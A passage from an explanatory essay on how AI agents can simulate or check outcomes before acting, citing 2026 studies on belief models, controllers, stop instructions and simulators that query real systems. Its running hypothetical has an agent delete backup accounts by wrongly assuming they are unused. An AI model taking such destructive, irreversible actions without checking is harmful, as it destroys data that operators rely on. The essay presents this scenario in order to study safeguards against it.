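The report's usefulness depends on its list, however. In one household task, Sonnet had to find an egg, heat it and put it in the garbage can. The egg was already there. With only the simple simulator, Sonnet searched the fridge, the shelves, the drawers and other likely places until it ran out of steps. With the belief-based model, it received a list that included the garbage can and eventually looked there. The list corrected Sonnet's assumption about where people keep eggs because it came from the game's own rules, which the researchers had supplied.

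A language model that had to write the list might have left out the garbage can, for the same reason that Sonnet was slow to look there. The update rule cannot correct this, because a place that starts with zero probability stays at zero, and this version has no category for possibilities nobody has thought of. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown the value of an accurate belief but have not yet shown how to learn one in a realistic setting.

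A small simulated coding task in *Bellman Language Models* (2026) gives an idea of how much it helps to report probabilities instead of a single prediction. A controller that ignored the hidden variables took an average of 29.9 minutes per task, and one that tracked their probabilities took about 27.9. A controller that treated the most likely hidden state as certain kept repeating itself and took 238.8 minutes. A check that relies on a single prediction makes much the same mistake, although the consequences will not always be so severe.

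A controller that knew the hidden state needed only 18.8 minutes. In this task, knowing the facts therefore helped several times as much as tracking the uncertainty about them. A language model wrote the task and its probabilities, so the ratio may be quite different in real work.

An agent also has to act on a report of missing information. Bonagiri and colleagues told 12 models to stop if they needed more information to act safely or could not rule out harm. On a scale from 0 to 3, safety rose by an average of 0.40 and helpfulness fell by 0.03. Claude 4 Sonnet stopped in 72% of cases and its safety score rose from 1.01 to 2.22, while Llama 3.1 8B never stopped. Merely mentioning that the models could stop had much less effect. Every test case contained a potential danger, so the results do not show how often the instruction would interrupt harmless work.

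### Looking at the real system

Reading the real system before acting is the only remedy that can settle what the accounts table contains. There are several ways to do it:

- **Read-only query.** The agent lists the rows that the delete command would match. The backup accounts appear in the list, probably with names that give them away.
- **Dry run.** Many tools can report what a command would do without doing it. A database can also carry out a deletion provisionally, show the deleted rows and then cancel the change.
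- **Snapshot.** The system saves its state so that someone can restore it later. This does not reveal the backup accounts before the deletion, but it makes the mistake easier to undo, provided that the snapshot is stored somewhere the command can't reach.
- **Copied environment.** The agent runs the command on a copy and examines the result.

Running the delete command on a copy of the table might not expose the failure, because the command would succeed there as it does on the real table, and the agent would see a success message. The failure would appear only if the copy also ran the nightly backup and someone waited for it, or if the agent read the list of deleted accounts.

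A little real information can greatly improve a simulation. In the imitation shop from *From Word to World*, GPT-4o completed 29.4% of its tasks when it acted directly. When it planned its purchases inside the Qwen-based simulator and Li and colleagues replayed them in the shop itself, it completed 16.5%, or 56% as many. The ratio rose to nearly 100% when they started the simulations from real search results. The agent was then choosing among products that existed, and the simulator only had to predict what happened next.

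The size of this gain depends on how bad the simulator was to begin with. A simulator built on Llama reached 77% with the same agent, without real search results. The ratio measures whether whole plans carry over to the real shop, so it isn't a miss rate.

In *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica*, Li, Inan and colleagues (2026) go further and let the simulator look things up before it writes each predicted reply. It can make up to six read-only requests to the real environment per reply, such as opening a file or looking up a record. It can also run a short Python program to build the reply, so that it does not have to reproduce a long document from memory.

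The experiment uses the agent's own model as the simulator, so it tests what happens when the two share every prior but the simulator can read. The agent works through a whole task in simulation, and the resulting plan then runs in the real environment. The table gives success rates for a single plan by Qwen3.5-35B-A3B in customer service, everyday apps (AppWorld) and office work. The trained simulator is the smaller Qwen-AgentWorld model, which Alibaba built on the same base.

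| Tasks | Prompted simulator | Trained simulator | Simulator that reads the real system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline customer service | 36.0% | 54.0% | 66.0% |
| Retail customer service | 7.0% | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| AppWorld, easiest level | 17.1% | 17.8% | 40.3% |
| AppWorld, hardest level | 1.6% | 7.4% | 13.6% |
| Office work with one app | 11.8% | 60.2% | 61.3% |
| Office work with three apps | 2.7% | 14.3% | 21.4% |

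Across all the models and settings, the simulator that could read beat the prompted one by an average of 40 percentage points, and beat the trained one by 12 points wherever the team compared them. Some of this advantage came from the Python tool, because success fell when the team removed it. All three simulators in the table are the agent's own model or a retrained version of it, so model family cannot explain the differences between them. Access to the facts evidently mattered a great deal, even when nothing made the simulator's assumptions independent of the agent's.

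Reading one item at a time is also more efficient than choosing in advance what to read. Suppose the fact that matters lies at the end of a chain of $D$ look-ups, and each item points to one of $K$ possible next items. A simulator that follows the chain needs at most $D + 1$ reads. One that must choose all its reads beforehand needs at least

$$\left(1 - \delta - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\right) K^D,$$

where $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of error and $\beta$ is the number of bits in the fact. With three look-ups, ten possibilities at each, a 10% chance of error and a ten-bit fact, that is 4 reads compared with at least 800. In the accounts example, a row might show that an account signs in by key, the key might lead to a scheduled job, and the job might turn out to be the nightly backup.

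The simulator still has to decide what to read, and the shared assumption can affect that choice. A simulator that assumes empty fields mean an account is unused might count the matching rows without opening any. A fixed rule avoids this by requiring the agent to list the affected rows before any deletion, whatever the simulator predicts. A developer can also combine remedies by having an adversarial simulator propose ways the command could do harm, then running a query to test each one.

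Querying the environment takes time, may expose private data to the model and can slow down a busy system. Some requests that look like reads also change something. Opening a link, for example, can confirm a subscription. Li and colleagues therefore allow only requests from an approved list. They also explain that many companies cannot copy the whole environment instead, because it may hold millions of records under different privacy and access rules. Even a perfect copy helps only if the agent can use it, and most of the agents Qian and colleagues tested could not do so reliably.

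A copy also leaves out whatever lies beyond the company's own systems. It can show that the agent's program sent a payment request and include a customer's past emails, but it can't show whether the bank will accept the request or what the customer will write next. Ni and colleagues measured the effect of this kind of missing information in the board game Diplomacy. Their best simulator predicted the whole next board correctly 65.1% of the time when it received every player's orders, and 20.8% of the time when it received only the agent's. Longer histories and larger models reduced this difference only slightly.

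In the phases of Diplomacy when the players' armies and fleets interact most, none of the simulators beat a simple rule that carried out the agent's orders and had everyone else do nothing. Other people's actions matter less when the agent's own action largely determines the result. In a second test, with trades from the prediction market Polymarket, learning the other traders' orders barely improved forecasts of how the price would move after the agent placed a large order. Deleting accounts is more like placing that order, whereas refusing a customer a refund is more like Diplomacy, because the result depends more on what other people do.

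The real system can also change between the agent's check and its action. If an administrator creates a new backup account just after the agent lists the accounts, a command that deletes every account with an empty last-login field will delete that one too. The agent can avoid this by deleting only the accounts it has checked and found unused.
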